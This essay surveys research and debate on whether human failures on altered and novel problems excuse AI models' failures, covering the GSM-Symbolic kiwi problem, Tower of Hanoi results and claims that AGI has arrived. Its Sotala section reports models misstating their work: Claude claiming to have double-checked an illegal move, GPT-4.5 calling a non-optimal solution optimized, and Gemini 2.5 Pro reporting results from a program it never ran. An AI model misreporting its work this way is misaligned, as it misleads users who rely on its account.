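# Human failures on novel and altered problems as a baseline for judging AI generalization

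## The argument from AI failures and the reply that people fail too

Generalization in artificial intelligence (AI) is a system's ability to handle problems that differ from those in its training data. Researchers test it by altering a familiar problem or inventing a new one, then checking whether the system scores lower than it does on familiar problems. When it does, some commentators conclude that the system was only repeating stored patterns and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with about the breadth and adaptability of the human mind, is still a long way off. Others reply that people also do badly on altered and unfamiliar problems, so the critics are holding machines to a standard that people do not meet. Psychologists had documented such human failures for decades before these systems existed, and researchers now compare people and machines on the same problems.

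Most of the AI systems in this dispute are large language models (LLMs), which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An LLM splits its input into small units called tokens, computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, illustrate this with the prompt "three plus two is". They say the model continues with "five" because that word most often came next in training, and that it does no addition. The two sides disagree about whether this also explains how a large model works through a longer problem. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, are LLMs trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

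To compare such systems with people, researchers need a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Strohmaier and colleagues took 20 word problems from PISA, the international school test, on which 15-year-olds had averaged 41%. The reasoning model o3 solved all of them in each of five attempts. It also solved 20 parallel problems that the researchers wrote in case the published ones had been in its training data. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) used a different baseline, 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each adult answered six riddles in a quiet room, writing out answers and explanations with no time limit. A model that outscores 15-year-olds in an exam might well score lower than adults working under these conditions on the same problems.

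### The skeptic's argument

A skeptic in this debate takes current AI's failures on altered or novel problems as evidence that it is far from general intelligence. The skeptic's argument has four steps.

1. A model solves a familiar problem, or most of a well-known set of problems.
2. The same model fails when someone changes the problem in a way that should not trouble a solver who understands it.
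3. So the earlier success came from recall of patterns in the training data, and not from reasoning.
4. General intelligence requires coping with what one has not met before, so a system that works by recall is far from having it.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a post of June 2025, the scientist and author Gary Marcus argued that neural networks generalize within the range of data they have seen, but that their generalizations tend to break down outside it. He traces this argument to his own work of 1998. He was responding to a paper by Apple researchers that tested reasoning models on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Anthropic's model Claude solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and with eight discs almost never. Marcus concluded that the chances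 of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

### The kiwi problem

The best-known illustration, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), is older and simpler. A team at Apple took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. They turned these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. If models had merely memorized the published questions, they should do worse on the new versions, and 21 of the 25 models did score higher on the original questions than on a typical refilled set. For the best models the gap was small.

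The same team then made a harsher test, GSM-NoOp, by adding to each problem a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Size does not affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem gave current prices for some shopping and mentioned that things had been 10% cheaper the year before. OpenAI's o1-preview, then among the strongest reasoning models, took 10% off the total and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

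The scores below, from Mirzadeh and colleagues, are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K, original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 76.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Worked examples did not reliably solve the problem. When the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant remark, some models barely improved, though others that were weaker on the ordinary questions did much better. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models turned such remarks into operations because similar remarks had usually called for one in the training problems. They inferred that the models' reasoning is mostly pattern matching.

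GSM-Symbolic did not test people. It claims that nobody would expect a grade-school student with real mathematical understanding to vary so much when only the names change, and a footnote describes the chance of a person making a mistake on such arithmetic, especially with scratch paper, as very low. That may well be right about the arithmetic, but the comparison also requires knowing how many people would wrongly subtract the small kiwis, which the paper did not measure.

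It is hard to tell whether the remark still misleads newer models, because the Apple team did not release the NoOp questions. Qu and Gomes (2026) therefore wrote their own version for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math*. They collected 720 wrong answers, across 37 templates, in which Llama-3.3-70B used the irrelevant number in its reasoning. Two studies of school mathematics in Bangla also found that distracting details reduce accuracy. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% in accuracy when the researchers added two such details. In *DAGGER* (2026), ordinary language models lost up to 40.7 points and reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9. These losses may be larger than they would be in English, because Bangla has far less training text.

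Newer models do better on related problems. Strohmaier and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 39 classic trick problems from research on mathematics teaching, which a solver gets right only by thinking about the situation described. GPT-3.5-turbo gave acceptable answers 51.3% of the time and GPT-5 80.0%, compared with 98.0% for GPT-5 on GSM8K. The weakness therefore shrank but persisted after 2024. All of these models are older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the kiwi result is not direct evidence of how those perform.

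### Three forms of the reply

Marcus himself relayed the objection, which he credits to an anonymous account on X, that many ordinary people also fail to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He called this a weakness in the Apple paper's argument. But "people fail too" can mean at least three things, each of which challenges a different step in the argument and needs different evidence.

The most modest version of the reply challenges the logic of step 4. People have general intelligence and still fail on altered problems, so such a failure cannot by itself prove that general intelligence is absent. For example, Strohmaier and colleagues describe a 1980 French study in which researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain is, and 78% of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. This version of the reply is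 hard to refute, but it doesn't rule out using failure rates as evidence. If 5% of adults subtracted the small kiwis and a model did so in 37% of its answers, the difference would still be evidence of something.

A stronger version of the reply, which challenges step 3, holds that people and models fail through the same kind of process. If children answer the captain question by doing arithmetic on whatever numbers it contains, then a model that subtracts the kiwis is doing what children do, and the skeptic has to say either that both reason imperfectly or that neither reasons. Strohmaier and colleagues support part of this reply. They explain that students often translate numbers and keywords straight into an equation without picturing the situation, and that models make the same errors. But they reach the skeptic's conclusion. A child may know that the question about the captain's age is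 nonsense and give a number because school rewards numbers, whereas the models, in the researchers' view, never picture the situation at all. The researchers had no student data of their own to compare with the models' answers, and similar mistakes can have quite different causes.

Qu and Gomes looked for the cause inside the model. Drawing on psychologists' accounts of how people solve word problems, they proposed four stages: strip away the story, plan the operations, fill in the numbers, and compute. They then took questions that Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong and replaced the model's internal state with its state from a version containing a harmless filler sentence. Doing this in the early layers, up to layer 22 of 80, restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, where the model has settled on its operations, it had almost no effect. Next they doubled the output of 134 attention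 heads, components that move information between positions in the text, which they had found to counteract the wrong plan. The model then got 51% of the failed questions right, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of heads picked at random elsewhere. These results count against the idea that the model simply looks up an answer, since it seems to form a plan that the remark then corrupts. Qu and Gomes ran no human participants, so the study does not establish that people go wrong at the same stage.

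The remaining version of the reply is that the tests were unfair to the models, which undercuts step 2. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the refilled GSM-Symbolic questions on 20 of the original models, using statistics that don't treat 50 copies of one question as independent. Only 8 models showed a significant change. The refilled questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases, so harder arithmetic probably explains some of the apparent loss of reasoning. The study did not cover the irrelevant-remark test, so it doesn't affect the kiwi result.

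Mirzadeh and colleagues had already responded to a similar criticism in a revised version of their paper. They conceded that the drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that a reasoner who has truly understood a question should get every renamed copy of it right, so any variation across the copies counts against the model. This argument brings back the comparison with people, whose results also vary, as Mirzadeh and colleagues grant. They believe that human variation is extremely small but did not test this.

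### Altered, novel, and merely strange

The human failures cited in this debate also come from different kinds of problem. An altered problem is a well-known problem changed so that its familiar answer or method no longer applies. For example, four 2.5-liter containers fill ten one-liter bottles, but if the containers are changed to 2.5-meter planks, they yield only eight one-meter planks, because the leftover half-meters do not join up. A solver who divides as usual gets ten. The kiwi problem is also an altered problem. Its arithmetic is ordinary, but the school habit of using every number in the text leads to a wrong answer.

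A problem is novel if the solver has not seen its content or solution method before. The Tower of Hanoi is novel to a child who sees the pegs for the first time, but hardly novel to a language model because, as Marcus points out, code that solves it is widely available online.

Some problems combine familiar logic with unfamiliar content. "All blickets are daxes, all daxes are wugs, so all blickets are wugs" has the same form as an argument about dogs, mammals and animals, and anyone who accepts one should accept the other. Psychologists call it a content effect when performance changes with the subject matter while the logical form stays the same. The best-known examples come from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, and the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. Someone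 who gets the blickets argument wrong depends on familiar content. That is a different failing from being fooled by the planks, and it may tell us little about how the same person would handle a puzzle nobody has seen.

### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that GSM-Symbolic did not collect: how often people go wrong on altered and novel problems, which people do, and how much time they are given. It is also about whether models and people go wrong on the same items and for the same reasons. The sides differ on what a failure shows, because a solver may lack an ability or may have it and not use it on a given test, a distinction that cognitive scientists call competence and performance. They differ on what makes a problem new, when a person has had a few years of school and a model has been trained on a good part of the web. They also differ on what these failures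 imply about the distance to general AI. Agreeing on the human scores would not settle that question, since Marcus wants AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and a machine that fails as often as people do would not satisfy him.

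## The case that skeptics ask of machines what people cannot do

The shortest statement of this case is a tweet by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI: "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u." He was replying to the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who had called language models "stochastic parrots" to distinguish what the models do from what human minds do. According to an essay in the magazine Nautilus, he may have had in mind the decades of research showing that people also learn by finding statistical patterns in their surroundings. Cognitive scientists agree that people learn this way, but it doesn't follow that they learn only this way, so the fuller versions of the case have to explain where human reasoning comes from and how reliable it is.

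### Logic as a late achievement

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered such an explanation in 2022, in a dispute with Marcus. Alexander had predicted that the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would soon disappear, because later versions of GPT had already fixed most of the mistakes Marcus had listed for earlier ones. Marcus agreed that the newer models probably answered more questions correctly, but he attributed this to larger amounts of text and held that they still lacked "cognitive models of the world", or an inner picture of how things work. He offered to bet that he could find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected Marcus to find them.

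Alexander and Marcus disagreed about what GPT's failures meant. As Alexander understood him, Marcus was arguing that GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make, that nobody with a model of the world would make them, and that GPT therefore has no such model. So Alexander asked "the local five-year-old" the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, which raises the question of whether she had a model of the world either. Five-year-olds reason less well than adults, but Alexander thinks their brains do the same things as adult brains, only worse.

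One child's score isn't an estimate for five-year-olds in general, let alone for adults, and luck could easily account for a gap of ten points in either direction. Marcus was also looking for GPT's weak spots, not children's, so his questions probably understate how well GPT-3 would have done on everyday ones. And a small child may miss a question because she lacks knowledge, not because she reasons badly. One of Marcus's prompts involved a lawyer and a bathing suit, for example, and she may not know what lawyers wear to court. The result casts doubt on the claim that no human would make such mistakes, but only if her mistakes resembled GPT's, and we can't tell that from a percentage.

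More broadly, Alexander suspects that the brain learns to reason by predicting patterns and building up layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers "cohere into something that looks like formal logic". On this view, people reason logically only some of the time, and only if they are old enough, awake, concentrating, and at home in a culture that values abstract thought. He supports the last condition with the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants, who declined to draw conclusions about places they hadn't seen. He also notes that his brain is in some sense a supercomputer, yet he has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head, because it has to imitate multiplication with machinery that does something else. GPT-3 seemed to him "a trash heap of patterns" that sometimes manages to reason, "just like me".

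None of this shows that human logic is only pattern-matching. People would be just as likely to do mental arithmetic badly if they had a separate faculty for modelling the world that was slow and easily tired, which is roughly the view Alexander attributes to Marcus. Alexander admits this and puts himself "close to 50-50". He is more confident of the narrower claim that GPT's failures had not ruled out his account. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many and reasoned noticeably better. In what he calls an irresponsible guess, Alexander puts the brain at a thousand times the size of GPT-3, so he could not see how the smaller systems' mistakes showed where the improvement would stop.

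His remarks on concentration draw on Sarah Constantin's 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, which describes reading samples of text written by GPT-2. The samples looked like ordinary news stories, press releases and fantasy novels when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated she noticed unicorns named for their "distinctive horn" that had four horns a sentence later, and a battle scene in which the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. A few of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when they tried. She concluded that OpenAI had built something that could pass for human with "humans on autopilot".

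Constantin also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who reports something close to an altered problem from his classroom. After eighteen years of marking essays, he thought the median student learned mainly which words tend to go together. When the correct answer to an exam question differed from the one those associations suggested, most students usually got it wrong.

These are the impressions of one reader and one teacher. Constantin thought that machine learning could match the effortless pattern recognition of someone skimming, but that focused attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond it. A person who overlooks the extra horns can reread the passage carefully. Her essay therefore supports the claim that people spend much of their time relying on pattern recognition, but also the skeptic's suspicion that GPT-2 could do nothing else. Human baselines are also hard to measure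 because scores depend on how hard the participants try.

### An inflated picture of the human mind

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for an error he sees in comparisons of this kind. It combines anthropocentrism with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. Anthropocentrism here means defining a mental ability by the form it takes in people, as when someone assumes that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map, although bats might build one from echoes. The exaggerated view comes from introspection and cultural tradition rather than experiments. Together, they lead people to judge other minds by a standard that real humans don't meet.

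Buckner took the idea from research on animals. Some studies compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Others tested children with familiar objects and chimpanzees with artificial ones. People who believe that human thinking doesn't depend on such supports tend to overlook these differences and attribute the children's higher scores to greater mental ability.

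Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applied this to deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind most current AI. Critics often complain that these networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that common sense undercounts human training. He would count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one, because human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second and the brain replays experiences many times during sleep and daydreaming. Vision alone would supply about 6,000 or 7,000 images in that time, so most of his figure depends on replay, which is much harder to count.

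His treatment of "rubbish images" is closer to the dispute about altered problems. These pictures seem meaningless to people, but a network confidently labels them as familiar objects. The network has to choose a label and cannot answer that the picture shows nothing, as a person normally would. When the psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to choose from a fixed list of labels, as the network must, they guessed the network's choices with high accuracy. The network's errors can look like proof that it never learned what the objects are, but part of the apparent difference from people came from the limited answers it could give.

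Buckner's warning also applies to GSM-Symbolic, which expected schoolchildren to vary little but did not test them. His paper offers little further defence of language models because he deliberately leaves out language, as well as whether networks can transfer what they have learned to radically different tasks, combine ideas in new ways, or tell causes from correlations. He calls these open empirical questions, and they matter most to skeptics about general AI.

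Others have since extended the complaint to language models. Tremblay (2026) argues in *Shared Minds*, a review of 363 articles, that positions such as the stochastic-parrot argument often depend on "idealised views of human cognition" that the evidence contradicts. Tremblay also acknowledges that humans and machines differ in embodiment and in intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something.

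Some critics had asked whether language models were "actually reasoning", because the models rely on simple heuristics or do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that occur often in their training data. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) think these critics were assuming, without saying so, that reasoning must be purely algebraic. An algebraic reasoner works only with the form of a statement. From "X is bigger than Y" it concludes that Y is smaller than X, and it is equally sure whether X and Y are seas and puddles or two words it has never seen.

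Neither people nor models would count as reasoning by the algebraic standard. Both use heuristics and do better with familiar situations. When Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models the same logic problems, both were more accurate if the content supported the right answer. The researchers propose that abstract reasoning "may be a graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both.

A critic can reject the assumption, which Lampinen and colleagues call implicit and so have to infer from what the critics wrote. The critic could instead hold that a reasoner needs only the ability to set content aside when it gets in the way, and that people have more of this ability than models do. Experiments could settle that claim, since it is about degree. The charge that skeptics ask of machines what people cannot do is stronger against a skeptic who treats any influence of content as proof that no reasoning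 took place.

### When a toy puzzle proves too much

A similar reply applies to the Tower of Hanoi results that Marcus cited. The shortest solution for a tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Hardly anyone could write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake. A sensible person who needed them would write a short program, and the models can write that program too. On the larger towers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often said the list was too long to produce by hand, supplied the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list of moves. If a wrong list shows that a system cannot reason in a way that generalizes, then almost no person can either. Another puzzle in the Apple paper, a river crossing, has no solution at the larger sizes tested, so even a perfect reasoner would have failed those.

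Defenders of the models say that critics who argue this way acknowledge the systems' impressive abilities, find a small artificial task on which the systems fail, and conclude that the abilities were an illusion. That conclusion follows only if reasoning is all or nothing, so that one failure to carry out a general procedure shows that everything else was memory. If reasoning comes in degrees, it is more useful to ask how far a solver's learned shortcuts carry over to the problems people care about. Anyone who claims that the limit is fundamental also needs a reason to expect it to persist in bigger, better-trained models. GPT-3 could barely do few-digit arithmetic, but that turned out not to be a fundamental limit.

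This reply is strong against the conclusion that the models cannot reason. It is weaker against the complaint that they are unreliable over long procedures, which the puzzle results do support. It doesn't apply to the kiwi problem, which takes only three short steps and can be solved without a program and without subtracting the five small kiwis.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

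Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) make the boldest version of the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which *Nature* invited and published in February. They argue that by reasonable standards, AI does have human-level intelligence. All four work at the University of California, San Diego, in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reproduces several of the central passages in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

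Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. We judge whether other people qualify by what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. The four researchers want machines judged the same way. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the argument, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes holding an adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people have made. The researchers judge that the leading models had reached the lower two tiers, whereas we credit individual people with general intelligence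 on "much weaker evidence".

Chen and colleagues give failures little weight because they don't require general intelligence to be free of error. To the objection that language models state falsehoods with confidence, they answer that people have false memories and cognitive biases and are often confident about those. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". But the evidence for this claim consists mostly of successes, such as examinations, olympiads and conversation. A skeptic who believes that such successes come from familiar material will want to see results on altered problems, and the fact that people are fallible in general doesn't show whether they would fail on those.

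Philosophers objected quickly, and Tim Maudlin's comment under the Daily Nous post directly challenged the appeal to fairness. He describes a gigantic look-up table that holds a good reply to everything anyone might type. It would behave intelligently, he says, but nobody would call it intelligent. So behaviour is only evidence, and what it is evidence of depends on what else we know about its source. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that manufacturers have spent years making convincing imitations. On this view, what we know about how machines and people came to produce their answers may justify asking more of the machines.

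Chen and colleagues can reply that the look-up table is impossible in practice, but Maudlin expects this and says it misses his point, since the table shows that good output is possible in principle without intelligence. A better reply would be that language models aren't much like the table, but making it would require them to discuss what happens inside the models, which their method was supposed to make unnecessary.

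### The shared argument, step by step

Underneath their differences, these writers rely on something like the following.

1. Current models fail on some altered and novel problems. (Empirical.)
2. People also fail on such problems, at rates that are not much lower under comparable conditions. (Empirical.)
3. People have general intelligence. (An assumption, which Chen and colleagues state openly.)
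4. A failure that doesn't disqualify a person shouldn't disqualify a machine. (A principle of fair comparison.)
5. Therefore the models' failures do not show that they lack general intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes that the models fail or that people are generally intelligent. The argument most needs data on how often people fail, but its popular versions offer little beyond one five-year-old, some tired or inattentive readers, and a professor's recollection of his students. Psychologists have much better evidence. No experiment will settle whether the principle of fair comparison is right, though Maudlin's fruit example gives a reason to doubt that equal scores always deserve equal credit.

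The conclusion removes an objection to calling the models generally intelligent but gives no reason to call them that. The *Nature* claim also requires that the models match people across almost the whole range of cognitive tasks, which is an empirical claim, and that matching people's behaviour is enough for general intelligence, which Maudlin denies.

Most of the others claim less. Buckner says he isn't trying to show that neural networks are intelligent. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, ask only that those who dismiss the models as "just next-token predictors" justify the dismissal. Lampinen and colleagues describe a resemblance between human and machine reasoning without deciding whether either is general. In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors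 on practical reasoning problems, and a 40% chance that general AI, when it came, would have needed no further change of paradigm. Refuting Chen and colleagues therefore doesn't answer Buckner, whose complaint would stand even if no existing machine were intelligent.

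## The case that human failures do not excuse the machines

A skeptic can accept that people often fail on altered problems and still hold that this does not excuse the models' failures. Marcus took this position in June 2025, when he conceded that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and he developed it soon afterwards in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Some of his reasons depend on models doing worse than people, and others don't. One way to separate them is to suppose that models matched the average person on every altered problem and ask how well each reason would still hold.

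### Better than people

Marcus thinks it is fair to expect machines to succeed where people fail. A car can keep going long after a runner is exhausted, a calculator doesn't slip in its arithmetic, and people invented computers to do long, repetitive calculations without error. He doesn't want an AGI to forget to carry the one just because humans sometimes do, and he wouldn't trust global infrastructure to such a system.

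Marcus also accuses the companies' defenders of a "bait and switch". The companies promised an AGI that would revolutionize the world, but when their systems fail, the defenders ask for some credit because people make mistakes too. A machine exactly as fallible as an ordinary person might still be impressive, but the companies raised billions of dollars by promising more than that.

Marcus's third complaint is that much simpler software already solves the Tower of Hanoi. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved it by computer in 1957, and first-semester students now write programs that solve it without error. Marcus thinks language models are often a step backwards from those programs.

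All of this bears more directly on usefulness than on generality. A calculator does arithmetic reliably but has no general intelligence, and a student's Hanoi program can only move discs. If general intelligence required a computer's reliability, no human would have it. Chen and colleagues therefore hold that a general intelligence needn't exceed human abilities. Marcus can answer that AGI is an engineering goal and that he has always set the goal higher. That is a legitimate definition, but it means he and Chen's group can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The complaint about broken promises is fair when aimed at the companies that made them, but it doesn't apply to someone like Buckner, who made no such promises.

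Reliability does bear on generality in one way, since we call a person's ability general partly because it lets us predict what else they can do. The models Apple tested could handle six discs but failed by eight, so anyone who had tested them only on small towers would have thought they had mastered the puzzle. Marcus concludes that users can't know in advance which model will handle which size of problem, or a slightly different problem, and so have to test everything. This objection would still apply to a model that matched the average human score if nobody could foresee where it would fail.

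Marcus concedes that bigger models may do better. Readers of his essay reported correct solutions for eight and nine discs, although one succeeded only at off-peak times. But outsiders can't tell whether such an improvement comes from better reasoning or from extra training on that puzzle, and one of the readers wondered about this too.

The models can solve the tower by writing a program, which Marcus welcomes as support for his long-held view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic tools such as code and logic. He adds that a mathematics teacher who asks a student to do an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration. By the same reasoning, a model that retrieves the right code without understanding it will struggle when the puzzle changes. That may be so, but a combination of network and code is still a machine.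 If it can reach general intelligence, the network's failures without code are weak evidence of how far away general intelligence is. Marcus's case then rests on his further claim that the combination isn't yet reliable or general enough.

### The excuse of a poor memory

Marcus says that human failures often come from limited memory, and that a language model with gigabytes of memory "shouldn't have the same excuse". This difference would matter even if people and models scored equally. A person who loses her place after ninety moves may understand the puzzle perfectly, but a machine with a complete record of its moves must be failing for some other reason.

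The gigabytes are a poor measure of how much a model can keep track of, however, because most of them hold its parameters, which stay fixed while it works on a problem. The model has to work out where the discs are from the text in front of it, including the moves it has already written. It is therefore better off than someone playing in her head, but perhaps no better off than someone with pencil and paper. In a 2025 discussion of such failures on the forum LessWrong, a commenter thought that language models are very good with context and vagueness but struggle with "state and precision", and expected ordinary computer storage and tools to fix this.

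Marcus's argument also works only for long procedures. People who subtract the five small kiwis don't do so because of a bad memory, and the French children who calculated the captain's age from his sheep and goats hadn't forgotten anything. Limited memory therefore can't excuse human failures on short altered problems like these.

### Rules that apply to anything

Marcus's oldest argument gives a reason to expect models to fail. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, starts from the observation that people easily extend a rule to things they have never encountered. Someone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum" without knowing what either word means.

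1. To apply such a rule to any item whatever, a neural network would have to generalize outside the space of its training examples.
2. The kinds of network popular at the time cannot learn to do that.
3. So those networks cannot explain how people do it, though a network built to manipulate symbols might.

Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers, and every number in its training ends in 0. The unit that produces the last digit has been trained only to output 0. Its connections are separate from those of the other units, so what they have learned about copying a 1 doesn't help it. Given 1111, the network is likely to answer 1110. A person who has seen the same examples will usually guess that the rule is "copy the number". In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus compares such rules to algebraic equations. To form the progressive of an English verb, you add "-ing" to the stem,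 whatever the stem is, just as the Hanoi program works for any number of discs. He also cites his 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

The second step has aged worst because it concerns particular networks. According to *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), whether a learning algorithm extends a rule to unseen items depends on how the inputs are presented and how the algorithm is trained. Networks that use the same connections for every digit position can learn to copy a digit in a position where they have never seen it. Today's language models also use the same connections at every position, so the 1998 argument doesn't prove that they must fail. This leaves Marcus's empirical claim that neural networks tend to break down outside their training data.

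People often reason worse about unfamiliar content, so the human half of the contrast is weaker than the glork example suggests. The claim would also be in trouble if models matched people on every altered problem, since models should break down on those problems if it holds. Marcus could reply that the training data had grown to cover them. Checking that would require a principled way to determine what lies outside the range of a model trained on much of the web, and nobody seems to have one yet.

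### Mistakes that people notice

A person who gets a problem wrong may notice the mistake, or see it once somebody points it out, and then apply the corrected rule to the next problem. Skeptics say that models do this badly and make mistakes that few attentive adults would make. Iman Mirzadeh, who worked on both GSM-Symbolic and the later Apple puzzle paper, told Marcus that the team wasn't arguing that people have no limits. The team objected to the models' process, partly because giving them the solution algorithm had not helped.

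*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) includes an example in which Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three grid, with six named pieces and three empty squares, and asked for the smallest number of moves to a target position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved a piece called Snake into an occupied square, though it claimed to have double-checked its answer several times. In its diagrams, Snake vanished, then came back as another piece disappeared. When Sotala asked about the illegal move, Claude reworded the description but did not correct the move. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution that it called "carefully reasoned and optimized", but the shortest solution takes 15 moves.

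Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable method. Given the actual puzzle next, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. Claude had the knowledge but had failed to use it without a hint.

Sotala thinks models could learn each of these tasks with a little training. He worries that the enormous training they already had didn't carry over to problems a schoolchild might solve, and a general intelligence has to recognize when a problem is new and adapt to it. He admits that people also fall back on old habits. During a power cut, he once thought he could always play a video game until the electricity came back, then caught himself. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current AI progress models*, a post that builds on his, grants that people mix memories into what they see, but holds that with language models "there seems to be nothing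 but the dream-pieces".

A reader then tried the sliding puzzle by hand, writing everything out as text to imitate a language model. He moved a piece into an occupied square, forgot a move he had made, drew the position wrongly and confused it with the target. But he noticed each mistake, went back, and reached the 15-move solution. He argued that it was the shortest because every piece had moved only towards its goal. He was a single volunteer from a forum for people who like puzzles, so his attempt can't serve as a human baseline, and he could see the grid laid out on his screen. Still, it illustrates the argument better than a score would, since he and Claude made rather similar errors and only he recovered.

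The evidence on newer models is mixed. OpenAI's o3 solved the same puzzle by writing its own search program, and o4-mini also found a 15-move solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right kind of search but didn't run it, then reported that a solver had found a 23-move solution. A person would know they had not run the program, so this looks like a different sort of error from losing one's place. After discussion with readers, Sotala went from 70% to at most 30% confident that reasoning models would leave the overall picture unchanged. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) nevertheless reports that significant failures persist even in seemingly simple cases.

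Sotala also wrote that future models' success on his examples "will not update my position at all", since companies could train for them. He thus avoids the problem of critics who say models will never do a task and then see the next model do it. His position is also harder to refute, although he did say he would change his mind if larger models again generalized better at the earlier pace. One commenter replied that people generalize poorly too, and that undergraduates who have learned a puzzle often fail to use the solution when its names and appearance change.

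Researchers can test whether machine errors really differ in kind from human ones. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding simple statements. It concludes that the original study overestimated human performance and underestimated the models', and that people and weaker models had particular trouble with the same questions, which invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal words. This result covers only one kind of task, but it is evidence against the idea that models' mistakes are always unlike ours.

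Evidence for a difference between people and models comes from an experiment described in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, a longer version of their *Nature* reply to Chen and colleagues. People and models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models tended to give a firm answer anyway. A commenter at Daily Nous similarly argues that philosophy professors can say roughly where their answers may be weak. He would bet that these doubts match their actual errors, and he thinks a language model's errors are unpredictable.

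Equal scores on altered problems wouldn't refute this argument, because two solvers can get the same number right and still respond differently to the problems they get wrong. But its advocates would have to measure those responses too, by telling people and models that an answer is wrong, letting them try again, and recording how sure they were. If models also matched people on these measures, little of the argument would remain.

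### Whether minds and models are both black boxes

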